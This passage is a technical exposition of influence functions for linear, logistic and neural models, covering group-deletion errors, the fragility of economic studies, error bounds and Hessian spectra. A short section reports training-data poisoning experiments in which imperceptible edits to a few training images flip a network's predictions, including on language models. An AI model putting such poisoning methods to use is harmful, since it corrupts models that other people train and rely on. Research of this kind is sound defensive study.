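An observation with the rarer label has four times the estimated influence of one with the common label, because the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.2. In logistic regression, the leverage is h = q(1 − q)xᵀ(nH)⁻¹x, which is 1/20 for every observation here. Dividing by 1 − h makes both estimates more accurate but not exact, and the estimate for the common label becomes too large.

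The correction is inexact because it amounts to one step of Newton's method, which fits a quadratic to the loss on the remaining data at θ̂ and moves to the quadratic's minimum. In least squares the loss is quadratic, so one step reaches the answer. The curvature of the logistic loss changes with θ, so it takes more steps, although not many. In the example, a second step changes the estimate from −0.263 to −0.2875, and the true value is −0.2877.

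Koh and Liang also describe the influence formula as a single Newton step, but their step uses the curvature of the full dataset, while the one here uses the curvature of the data that remain after the deletion. Daryl Pregibon studied the step used here for logistic regression in 1981. Germán Rodríguez explains in his lecture notes that, with this step, the formula for linear models gives an approximate Cook's distance for logistic regression without refitting.

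### Removing several points

The deletion estimate for a group is the sum of its members' estimates, but the true effects need not be additive. In the regression with four points, the estimates for the first and last points sum to 0.187, while removing both raises the slope by 0.72. The exact single effects sum to 0.705, so most of this gap comes from the last point's leverage. The remaining 0.015 comes from an interaction between the two points, because once the last point is gone, the others lie exactly on a line and removing the first changes nothing.

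Interactions can be much larger than this. Suppose the data contain two copies of (6, 0), and the slope is 0.163. Removing either copy raises the slope by only 0.117, because the other copy still lowers it, but removing both raises it by 0.837. The two deletion estimates sum to 0.136, and the two exact single effects sum to 0.234. Statisticians call this masking because each outlier hides the other's effect.

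In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) derive the error for a group of k identical points. The Newton step for such a group is the summed influence estimate divided by 1 − kh. For the two copies, h is 36/86, so the divisor is 0.163 and the result is exactly 0.837. The correction for a group can therefore be large even when the correction for each member is modest.

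On real data, the sums were still useful. Koh and colleagues trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam emails and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. To make the task hard, they chose groups whose members would push the model in the same direction, such as clusters of similar examples or the points with the highest influence on one query. The predicted sizes were often badly wrong and usually too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test point. But the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99.

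They also studied groups of training examples that arise naturally. One dataset consisted of sentence pairs from crowdworkers, and the estimated effect of removing each worker's examples had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86 with the actual effect, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. In another dataset, where simple rules had labeled sentences about chemicals and diseases, a rule's influence increased with the number of sentences it labeled but not with its accuracy.

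Nothing guarantees such high correlations. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial datasets in which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs for some groups. In other artificial datasets, the two barely correlated even though each group contained only copies of one point. On four of the real datasets, however, the Newton step was close to the result of retraining, so most of the error in the influence estimates there must have come from using the curvature of the full dataset.

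A different way to improve the estimate is to add the next term of the Taylor series. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derive it for a group that makes up a share α of the data. If A is the sum of the group's deletion estimates and B is (1/n) times the sum of its matrices of second derivatives, the predicted change is

[(1 − 2α)A + H⁻¹B A]/(1 − α)².

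The product H⁻¹BA accounts for interactions because it contains a term for every pair of points in the group. The factors of 1 − α appear because Basu and colleagues raise the weights of the other observations to keep the total weight constant. For the first and last points of the example, α is ½ and the formula gives 0.554, which is still below 0.72 but much closer to it than 0.187.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Basu and colleagues found that the extra term made little difference to the estimates for small random groups. When they removed more than 36% of the data at random, the term almost always raised the Pearson correlation with retraining by more than 40%. For groups drawn from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. For a small neural network, the estimates did not correlate significantly with retraining, with or without the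 term. The extra term also makes the estimates non-additive, so sorting points by influence no longer finds the most influential group. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) provides error bounds for corrections of any order.

### Published findings that depend on a few observations

Sorting makes it practical to search for the worst possible deletion. Broderick and colleagues asked whether dropping less than 1% of a study's data could reverse its conclusion. Trying every set of 4 observations in a sample of 400 would take more than a billion fits, so they rank the observations by their deletion estimates, add up the largest estimates until the predicted change is enough to reverse the conclusion, and refit once without those observations. The target can be a coefficient or an endpoint of its confidence interval. For an endpoint, they also differentiate the standard error.

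They applied this to several well-known economic studies. The Oregon Medicaid study compared winners and losers of a health insurance lottery. The Progresa study measured how cash payments to poor households in Mexico affected consumption in those households and in ineligible ones in the same villages. Seven other trials, the largest of them in Mexico, measured how access to microcredit affected business profits.

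| Study and outcome | Original estimate (standard error) | Removals that change significance | Removals that change the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid: good self-reported health | 0.133 (0.026) | 162 (0.69%) | 275 (1.18%) |
| Medicaid: days without impaired activities | 1.317 (0.563) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |
| Progresa: poor households, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 435 (4.14%) | 697 (6.63%) |
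| Progresa: ineligible households, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 3 (0.07%) | 30 (0.70%) |
| Microcredit in Mexico: profit | −4.55 (5.88) | 14 (0.08%) | 1 (0.01%) |

Refitting confirmed every change in the table. In the Mexican trial, the deletion estimate for one of the 16,561 households was 4.95, and refitting without that household raised the effect from −4.55 to 0.40, as predicted. Leverage is negligible in a comparison of two large groups, so the estimate is nearly exact and the household's influence must come from its residual. If each group contained about half of the households, that residual was about 40,000 dollars per two weeks.

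The original Mexican effect was smaller than its standard error, so a change of sign is not very surprising. Removing 15 households is more telling, because it produced a statistically significant effect of the opposite sign, 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55. The sensitivity of the Medicaid results is also harder to dismiss, because most of the original p-values were well below 0.01. However, these deletions were chosen specifically to change the results, and Broderick and colleagues suggest treating such findings as less likely to carry over to a somewhat different population rather than discarding them.

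A result's fragility depends mostly on the size of the effect relative to σ, the square root of the sandwich variance V. Outliers are only part of the explanation. The Progresa researchers had already removed ineligible households with very high consumption, yet the results for ineligible households were much more fragile than those for poor ones. If the influences are roughly normal, dropping the worst 1% of observations moves the estimate by about 0.027σ. This shift does not shrink as the sample grows, whereas the standard error, σ/√n, does. By this calculation, once n exceeds about 5,400, dropping that 1% can reverse the sign of any result that is only just significant at the 5% level, even if the model is correct and the data contain no errors.

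*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) shows that extreme sensitivity to removals is exponentially unlikely in linear regression when the data are well behaved. This is consistent with the calculation above, because a shift of 0.027σ is small and reverses only small effects. The paper also reexamined the Progresa data and found that fitting with Huber's loss made the coefficients considerably more stable. In *Testing Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2025) derive the distribution of the largest influence that ordinary sampling variation would produce, so that a researcher can test whether the observed maximum is excessive.

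Refitting after a search gives the exact effect of removing the chosen observations, so it can prove that a result is fragile. It cannot prove that a result is robust, because the search may have missed a more damaging set. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, show that this happens even in regressions with one input and an intercept. One cause is a point with very high leverage and a small residual, and another is masking within a small clump of points far from the rest. Among the methods they compared, only a greedy search passed every test. It repeatedly computes the exact effect of removing each remaining point, deletes the point with the largest effect, and refits. With two copies of (6, 0), this finds the full change of 0.837, because the second copy's effect is measured after the first is removed.

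The linear estimate can also get the direction of a change wrong. In a more complex model of all seven microcredit trials, Broderick and colleagues tried to reduce the estimated variation of the effect between countries by dropping 0.5% of the data. The logarithm of the effect's standard deviation between countries was originally −2.31. The linear estimate predicted that it would fall to −4.07, but it rose to −0.15 when they refitted the model. Linear extrapolation often works badly near a boundary, such as zero for a standard deviation, even on a logarithmic scale.

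### Models with many parameters

Because the average leverage in least squares is p/n, the ordinary estimate gets worse as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations. To correct this, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose computing the Newton step for each point separately and adding the steps to predict the effect of removing a group. In linear and logistic regression, this means dividing each deletion estimate by 1 − h before summing. The rescaled estimates remain additive, so one can still search for influential groups by sorting. For the first and last points of the example, they sum to 0.705, and the true change is 0.72.

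Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the two estimates on five classification tasks with images, sounds and emails. They trained logistic regressions with 512 to 3,294 inputs on 1,600 to 9,600 examples and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates mostly agreed with the results of retraining, while the ordinary ones were usually too small. The difference was largest when data were scarce. On a dataset of film reviews, both methods worked when examples greatly outnumbered inputs, but the ordinary estimate got worse as the sample shrank. A strong penalty on the size of the coefficients also eliminated the difference between the estimates, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when observations are removed.

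These results help explain the high rank correlations that Koh and colleagues observed. If all observations have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − h multiplies every estimate by nearly the same number, so the ordinary estimates are too small but in the right order. When leverage varies, the order can also be wrong. On a task with photographs of cats and dogs, the relationship between ordinary estimates and actual effects depended on how the researchers chose the groups, and some groups with larger predicted effects had smaller actual ones. The rescaled estimates remained accurate.

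Rescaling corrects for a point's own leverage but not for masking. With two copies of (6, 0), the rescaled estimates sum to 0.234, but the true change is 0.837. The accuracy guarantee in *Rescaled Influence Functions* therefore requires little overlap between different observations, which in least squares means that xᵢᵀS⁻¹xⱼ is small for every pair. Duplicates violate this condition, but random points in a high-dimensional space satisfy it because they are nearly perpendicular.

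### Error bounds

Bounding the error of an influence estimate requires limiting how much the curvature can change between the full fit and the refit. Giordano's bounds do this by assuming that gradients and second derivatives stay bounded, and that the second derivatives change smoothly and remain invertible over the relevant region. Broderick and colleagues extend these bounds to hold simultaneously for every deletion of up to a fraction α of the data. For small enough α, the error of the linear estimate is at most C₁α and the change being estimated is at most C₂√α, so the bound on the error shrinks faster than the bound on the change as α decreases.

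The constants C₁ and C₂ are too loose to be useful in practice, and "small enough" may mean that α is below 1/n, which allows no deletions. The bounds also grow quickly with the number of parameters. For least squares with normally distributed inputs, *Rescaled Influence Functions* calculates that Giordano's bound applies only when the number of removed points k is below about n/p², and that the bound grows as k²p⁴/n². The corresponding bound for the rescaled estimate applies up to about n/√p and grows as k²√p/n². With a million observations and 100 parameters, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Giordano's bound applies up to 100 removed points and the rescaled bound up to 100,000.

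Even the Newton step is inexact when the loss is not quadratic. Koh and colleagues bound its error by a quantity proportional to k² and inversely proportional to the cube of the smallest curvature. Such proofs usually assume that the curvature stays above some positive value for all possible parameters. Logistic regression without a penalty violates this assumption because q(1 − q) approaches zero as the coefficients grow.

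Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, need curvature only near the point that the Newton step reaches. For logistic regression with normally distributed inputs, they obtain upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, provided that k and p are both much smaller than √n:

| Distance between | Average over random sets of k points | Worst set of k points |
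|---|---|---|
| Newton step and refit | kp/n² | (k² + kp)/n² |
| Influence estimate and Newton step | (k³ᐟ²p¹ᐟ² + k¹ᐟ²p³ᐟ²)/n² | (k² + k¹ᐟ²p³ᐟ²)/n² |

For a single random deletion, the Newton step is off by about p/n² and the influence estimate by about p³ᐟ²/n². The deletion moves the parameters by about √p/n, so the influence estimate has a relative error of about p/n, which is the average leverage, as in least squares. The relative error of the Newton step is smaller by a factor of √p. With a million observations and 100 parameters, the relative error is roughly 0.01% for the influence estimate and 0.001% for the Newton step. The influence estimate takes less computation and is accurate enough for almost any purpose at this scale.

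The Newton step keeps a clear advantage as long as k is much smaller than p. For the worst set of k points, that advantage can disappear once k is much larger than p, because both distances then grow as k²/n².

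## Applying the formula to a neural network

The error bounds above require the loss's curvature to stay positive, which is not guaranteed for a neural network. Koh and Liang applied the influence formula to networks anyway and checked it by retraining. They also extended it from the parameters to quantities that are more useful for debugging a model.

### From parameters to a query's loss

If the parameters change by a small amount Δθ, the loss on a query changes by about ∇L(query)ᵀΔθ. By the chain rule, the influence of a training point z on that loss is

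−∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

with both gradients taken at θ̂. Multiplying this by −1/n gives the predicted change in the query's loss when z is removed. The estimate combines two linear approximations, one for the parameters' response to the weight on z and one for the loss's response to the parameters.

For regression, we solved a separate linear system for each training point. Because H is symmetric, we can instead solve a single system for the query, s = H⁻¹∇L(query), and take the inner product of s with each training gradient. Scoring all 55,000 handwritten digits for one query then requires solving one system instead of 55,000. Koh and Liang approximated s with conjugate gradients or a stochastic method, neither of which builds the full matrix H.

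Any differentiable function of the parameters can replace the query's loss, and the choice affects how the training points rank. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, fitted a logistic regression to small pictures of clothing and measured the effect of taking one extra gradient step on each training image. They ranked the images by their effect on the query's loss and by their effect on its logit, the raw score the model gives to a class. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.41, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They can differ because an image may raise the correct class's logit but raise another class's logit more.

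### Influence and similarity

A simpler way to explain a prediction is to look for the training examples most similar to the query, for instance those with the largest inner product xᵀx_q, where x_q is the query's input. For logistic regression with labels 1 and −1, the influence on the query's loss is

−y_q y r_q r x_qᵀH⁻¹x,

where r is again the training point's error probability and r_q is the query's. The factor r_q is the same for every training point and does not affect the ranking. Removing both r and H⁻¹ leaves only the inner product, with a sign that depends on whether the labels agree. When Koh and Liang plotted this simplified score against the full influence for handwritten 1s and 7s, the points strayed far from the diagonal.

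A training 7 can lower the score of another 7, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose the pixels are usually lit together, so that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. The query is a 7 with only the first pixel lit, (1, 0), and a training 7 has brightness (0.5, 1). Their inner product is positive, so the training image appears to help. But H⁻¹ times (0.5, 1) is (−0.83, 1.67), so extra weight on the training image raises the second coefficient and lowers the first. Lowering the first offsets the effect of raising the second on images with both pixels lit. The query has only the first pixel lit, so its score as a 7 falls.

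The inverse Hessian changes the ranking in networks as well. Li and colleagues compared the effect of one gradient step with the effect predicted using H⁻¹. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 for the clothing pictures and 0.06 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. With correlations this low, one ranking cannot be used in place of the other, though we can't infer from them which is better.

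Koh and Liang also compared how two models correctly classified the same image of a fish. Both models had learned to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 images of each. The first was a support vector machine that compared images by the distance between their pixels. Training images closer to the test image had more influence on its prediction, and nearby fish mostly helped the prediction while dogs mostly harmed it. The second was Inception v3, a large pretrained image network with only its last layer retrained. Pixel distance predicted influence much less well in this model, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. Examples can also share internal computations without looking alike. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Adam and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with a transformer trained on two modular arithmetic tasks, where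 influence reflected which of the network's circuits each example relied on.

A drawback of the factor r is that the lengths of training gradients can vary by several orders of magnitude, as Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Misclassified or unusual examples have long gradients and can top the list for every query, which explains little about any particular prediction. Confidently classified examples have near-zero scores, which may be correct for deleting one of them, but a large group of such examples can jointly determine a prediction. One remedy, which Hammoudeh and Lowd credit to Barshan and colleagues, is to divide each score by the length of H⁻¹∇L(z). This ranks points by their effect on the query relative to their effect on the model as a whole.

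### Comparison with retraining

In Koh and Liang's leave-one-out test of logistic regression on the handwritten digits, the predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. The model had 7,840 parameters, one for each combination of pixel and digit, and was trained with a small penalty on their size.

They then repeated the test on a convolutional network. Since they had to retrain it many times, they limited it to 2,616 parameters and used a tenth of the training images. After 500,000 iterations it had not converged, and the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. They therefore added damping, replacing H with H + λI for λ = 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, each time training for another 30,000 steps from the learned weights. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

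Continued training would have changed the query's loss even if no image had been removed. Another 500,000 iterations on the full data lowered the network's average training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Koh and Liang show that, for a single Newton step, this drift moves the parameters by about the same amount whichever image is removed. A constant shift does not affect a correlation, so the test measures how well the formula predicts differences between removals. The correlation could be 0.86 even if the drift were much larger than the effect of removing any one image.

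The test included only the images with the largest estimates, so it could not detect an image with a small estimate but a large actual effect, or show whether the thousands of images with middling estimates were ranked correctly.

The experiment retrained the network from its learned weights (a warm start), which favors the formula because the formula describes how an existing solution shifts. Retraining from the original initial weights (a cold start) could lead to a different solution, but the experiment did not test this. The network also had fewer parameters than training images, whereas many modern networks are over-parameterised. Basu, Pope and Feizi later found that estimates for deeper networks were often wrong (*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, 2020), and Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why (*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*,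 2022).

### Losses with kinks

The formula needs second derivatives, which some losses lack. An SVM uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − s), where the margin s = yθᵀx is large when the model classifies a point correctly and confidently. The loss is zero when s is above 1 and rises linearly as s falls below 1. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at s = 1, where it does not exist.

Training points near the kink help hold the parameters in place, because any change that lowers their margins soon adds to the loss. A Hessian calculated from the straight pieces leaves out this effect. In Koh and Liang's SVM for 1s and 7s, the only remaining curvature came from the penalty, 0.005 times the squared length of θ, so H was 0.01 times the identity matrix and H⁻¹ simply multiplied every gradient by 100. Influence became a scaled similarity between inputs, and the estimates were much too large.

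Koh and Liang kept the SVM's fitted parameters but calculated influence with a smooth version of the loss:

SmoothHinge(s, t) = t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)).

The smoothed loss approaches the hinge loss as t goes to zero. With t = 0.001, its curvature is 1/(4t) = 250 at the kink but less than 0.05 at a margin of 0.99. The points closest to the kink therefore supply the curvature that the hinge loss lacks. For the 100 most influential points, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in the original hinge loss was 0.95 at t = 0.001 and 0.91 at t = 0.1.

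*Approximate Leave-One-Out for High-Dimensional Non-Differentiable Learning Problems* (2018) removes the need to choose the smoothing parameter t. It derives the leave-one-out formula for a smoothed loss, then lets the smoothing go to zero to get a formula for the original loss. Koh and Liang suggested that smoothing could also work for networks, whose most common unit, the ReLU, has a similar kink. But they compared smoothing with retraining on a linear SVM, and their convolutional network had smooth units.

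### Self-influence and wrong labels

A point's self-influence is its influence on its own loss. In the deletion version,

(1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

it is the predicted rise in the loss on z if the model no longer trains on z. It cannot be negative when all the eigenvalues of H are positive. A high value suggests that the model fits z mainly because z is in the training data, which is typical of examples with wrong labels. The calculation needs no test data.

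In least squares, self-influence is e²h, the squared residual times the leverage. Dividing it by ps² gives Cook's distance without the leverage correction. In the regression with four points, (3, 3) has the largest loss, 2.33, compared with 1.41 for (6, 0). But (6, 0) has a self-influence of 2.03, compared with 0.84 for (3, 3). A point with high leverage pulls the fit toward itself, which reduces its loss, so the loss can understate the point's influence.

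Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a reviewer who checks emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. Over 40 repetitions, checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking the highest-loss emails first or checking at random.

The method also works on networks. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original handwritten digits by self-influence for a small convolutional network and judged 16 of the top 20 to be mislabeled or ambiguous. An ambiguous digit may still have the right label, so a person has to make the final decision. *f-INE* (2025) reports that when 20% of the digits were mislabeled, its own method outperformed influence functions at finding them by an average of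 3.8%.

If some examples have trusted labels, one can instead rank training points by their estimated harm to the model's performance on those examples. Li and colleagues did this for ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% of them mislabeled. They used 5,000 other photographs as the trusted set.

| Ranking method | Wrong labels in top 1% | Wrong labels in top 10% |
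|---|---|---|
| Random | 19% | 20% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 25% | 22% |
| Inner product of gradients, without H⁻¹ | 84% | 51% |
| Influence, with H⁻¹ | 96% | 65% |

Similarity did little better than chance because it ignores how badly the model fits each training label. Weighting it by that error raised its share in the top 10% from 22% to 43%. The last two rows use the loss on the trusted examples as the target. Replacing that loss with the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes raised the figure for influence to 78%. A method that sums gradient products over saved training checkpoints, with the correct class's logit as the target, did better still, reaching 83% without H⁻¹.

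Results also depend on the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) identified the ten most harmful training examples for a misclassified handwritten digit and for a misclassified chest X-ray. All ten of the digits had deliberately flipped labels, but only three of the X-rays did. Some of the other X-rays had odd patterns or artifacts, so a high score can also indicate a problem other than a wrong label. Removing harmful examples can be worthwhile whatever makes them harmful. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes a robot-learning project that used influence functions to identify detrimental demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

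### Editing an input

Correcting a training example may be better than deleting it. Replacing z with an edited version z′ moves a weight of 1/n from one to the other, and the estimated change in the parameters is

−(1/n) H⁻¹[∇L(z′) − ∇L(z)].

The edit can be of any size, including a new label or a different word, because the calculation varies the weights of the two versions rather than blending their contents. In the four-point regression, changing (6, 0) to (6, 6) raises the slope by 0.72, exactly as predicted. The prediction is exact because the curvature H in least squares depends only on the inputs, so changing a response leaves it unchanged. Deleting the point does change H, which is why the deletion estimate was much too small. Editing an input also changes H. If (6, 0) becomes (5, 0), the predicted rise in the slope is 0.062 and the actual rise is 0.079.

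For a small change δ to a numerical input, the difference in gradients is approximately ∇ₓ∇L(z)δ, where ∇ₓ is the derivative with respect to the input. The predicted change in the query's loss is then

−(1/n) ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇L(z) δ.

The factor multiplying δ has one entry for each input feature, so it identifies the features through which a training point affects the query.

The same derivative measures how vulnerable a model is to tampering with its training data. Koh and Liang altered training images too slightly for a person to notice, then retrained the last layer of the dog-and-fish network. For 57% of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly, changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, which suits the formula. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that small edits could also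 shift the predictions of an image network whose layers were all trained, though results were weaker for language models.

Editing an example can be effective even when changing its weight is not. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples for four language models, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their responses shifted the behavior in the intended direction, and did so more than rewriting random examples. The experiment used influence only to choose the examples, so it does not test the formula for edits.

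### Tracing errors to four patients

Koh and Liang also used influence to find the cause of a known fault. They trained a logistic regression on about 20,000 diabetic patients, each described by 127 features, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so three of the remaining four children had been readmitted. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test data.

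Influence revealed the problem, but the coefficients did not, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the indicator for being a child. For a randomly chosen child whom the model misclassified, each of the four children in the training data was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had been readmitted made the prediction worse, and the fourth improved it. The input-edit derivative showed that the child indicator accounted for much of their influence.

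The scores correctly identified the records responsible, but this was a favorable case, because only four training records had the indicator switched on and little else in the data constrained its coefficient. For the same reason, the size of the estimates is unreliable. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the four records would have an average leverage of at least one quarter, and deleting all of them would leave the indicator's coefficient undetermined. Predicting how the model would behave without these records requires refitting it.

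## Flat directions, negative curvature and many minima

The derivation of the influence function assumed a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian. An over-parameterised network has neither, because the data leave most directions in parameter space undetermined even before we delete a training point.

### Deleting a point that the model fits exactly

Two weights and two observations are enough to show the problem. The model is y = θᵀx, and the observations are x₁ = (1, 0) with response 1 and x₂ = (1, 1) with response 3. Fitting the first observation exactly requires the first weight to be 1, and fitting the second requires the weights to sum to 3. The fit is therefore θ̂ = (1, 2), with zero residuals. This minimum is unique, and the Hessian's eigenvalues are 1.31 and 0.19, so every condition of the derivation holds.

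The deletion estimate for the second point is −S⁻¹x₂e₂, which is zero because the residual e₂ is zero. The actual effect of the deletion depends on how we refit, because any θ of the form (1, b) fits the first observation perfectly. With a warm start from θ̂, gradient descent stays at (1, 2) because the gradient there is already zero, so the estimate is exact. With a cold start from (0, 0), gradient descent changes only the first weight, because the second entry of x₁ is zero, and it ends at (1, 0). The prediction for x₂ then falls from 3 to 1 and the loss on it rises from 0 to 2, whereas the estimate implies no change in either.

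Both observations have a leverage of 1, so dividing the deletion estimate by 1 − h, which corrected the estimate in the earlier regression, gives 0/0 here. The Newton step of Rubinstein and Hopkins also fails, because it inverts the Hessian of the remaining data, which has a zero eigenvalue. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) shows more generally that, in models with many parameters, removing a point moves the estimate most when the point's gradient lies along flat directions of the leave-one-out Hessian.

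The derivative is correct. The minimum stays at (1, 2) for any positive weight w on the second observation, so the influence is zero at every such weight. The single minimum becomes a line of minima only at w = 0, which cannot be predicted by extrapolating from w = 1. If training time is limited, the learned parameters change gradually as w approaches 0 instead of jumping, because the curvature along the line is roughly w when w is small. With w = 0.001 and a step size of 0.5 on the summed loss, gradient descent from zero covers less than two-thirds of the distance to b = 2 in 2,000 steps.

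### The two parts of a network's Hessian

With more weights than observations, a linear regression has flat directions even on the full data, because n observations can supply curvature in at most n directions. A network also has a second source of curvature. If the network has one output f(θ) and the loss is ℓ(f), differentiating twice gives

∇²ℓ(f(θ)) = ℓ″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′(f) ∇²f.

Averaging the first term over the data gives the Gauss-Newton matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the output, and each example adds curvature in at most as many directions as the network has outputs. The second term comes from the curvature of the network and can have either sign. It is zero when every example is at the minimum of its own loss, because ℓ′ is then zero.

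Suppose we fit a network with two weights, a and b, and output ab to the numbers 2, 4 and 9 by squared error. The mean of these numbers is 5, so every pair with ab = 5 is a minimum. The minima form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Different starting points can lead to different minima.

| Position | Eigenvalues of H | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| a = b, ab = 5 | 10 and 0 | minimum, flat along the curve |
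| a = b, ab = 4.5 | 8.5 and 0.5 | not yet at a minimum |
| a = b, ab = 5.5 | 11.5 and −0.5 | just past a minimum |
| a = b = 0 | 5 and −5 | saddle point |

Here the flat direction does no harm. At each minimum, the equation Hv = ∇L(z) has infinitely many solutions, but they differ only by a movement along the curve and all give the same influence on the output. For the observation 9, that influence is 9 − 5 = 4, as for the ordinary mean. The pseudoinverse is a common way to choose among the solutions. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and ignores the flat directions, which gives the shortest v.

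In the two-weight regression, by contrast, the deletion created a flat direction along which the prediction for x₂ changes. A flat direction therefore matters for a query only if the query's output varies along it.

### Measured spectra

One can multiply a large network's Hessian by a vector without storing the matrix, using roughly as much compute as two gradient evaluations. The Lanczos method repeats such products to estimate how the eigenvalues are distributed.

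Most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) found that enlarging a small network only added eigenvalues at and around zero. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, found more than 99.99% of the eigenvalues near zero in image networks. Much of this is because the Gauss-Newton matrix can have no more nonzero eigenvalues than the number of training images times the number of classes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) examined a network with 28 million parameters and 50,000 training images. With ten classes, that allows at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, less than 2% of the total. A few eigenvalues, about one per class, are far larger than the rest. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) attributes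 these outliers to the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, and most of the remaining curvature to the other part.

Some small negative eigenvalues of the Hessian persist through training. Ghorbani and colleagues also saw large negative ones at the start, but these vanished within the first 1% of the steps. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* found that the small ones were still present after hundreds of passes through the data and two reductions of the learning rate. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) found them to be orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive eigenvalues, but that result came from small problems. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues measured a total negative curvature of 0.434 and a total positive curvature of 0.449 at the end of training.

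They suggest that dataset size explains the difference, since a network can correctly classify all the training images in a small dataset but not all of ImageNet. This fits the formula above, in which negative curvature comes only from examples with a nonzero ℓ′. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) likewise found that the sum of the negative eigenvalues was proportional to the training loss.

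Language models show the same features at a larger scale. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) used 1,200 Lanczos steps on a model with 150 million parameters, enough to resolve eigenvalues about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest. They found that the tail of the Gauss-Newton spectrum follows a power law, with the i-th largest eigenvalue roughly proportional to i^−0.96. An eigenvalue ten times further down the list is about nine times smaller, and no gap separates the curved directions from the flat ones.

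Meterez and colleagues also rescaled the Hessian the way their optimizer, Adam, rescales its steps. The negative eigenvalues of the rescaled Hessian were as large in magnitude as the positive ones with batches of 64 sequences, and considerably larger with batches of 1,024. The directions of negative curvature lay almost entirely in one type of layer, and the researchers suspect that they come from neurons that are nearly always inactive.

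Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found extremely large negative eigenvalues. They call their plot "only indicative". They took only ten Lanczos steps, and they measured the loss on Wikipedia text because OpenAI has not published the training data. A minimum of the training loss need not be a minimum of the loss on other text, so the result is only weak evidence about the curvature of the training loss at the end of training.

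The sign of a very small eigenvalue is also uncertain because the estimates have limited precision, so *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) counts an eigenvalue as negative only if its size exceeds 0.1% of the largest.

### What damping does to each direction

Replacing H with H + λI leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and adds λ to every eigenvalue. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the influence formula multiplies the gradient by 1/s, and the damped formula multiplies it by 1/(s + λ). With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for their convolutional network, the multipliers are:

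| Eigenvalue s | Undamped, 1/s | Damped, 1/(s + 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 99.99 |
| 0 | undefined | 100 |
| −0.001 | −1,000 | 111 |
| −0.0099 | −101 | 10,000 |
| −0.0101 | −99 | −10,000 |
| −5 | −0.2 | −0.2004 |

Damping barely changes the multiplier for strongly curved directions and caps it at 1/λ for flat ones. In the network with output ab, damping lowers the estimated influence of the observation 9 only from 4 to 3.996. It also makes slightly negative eigenvalues positive, so the formula treats those directions as if they curved gently upward.

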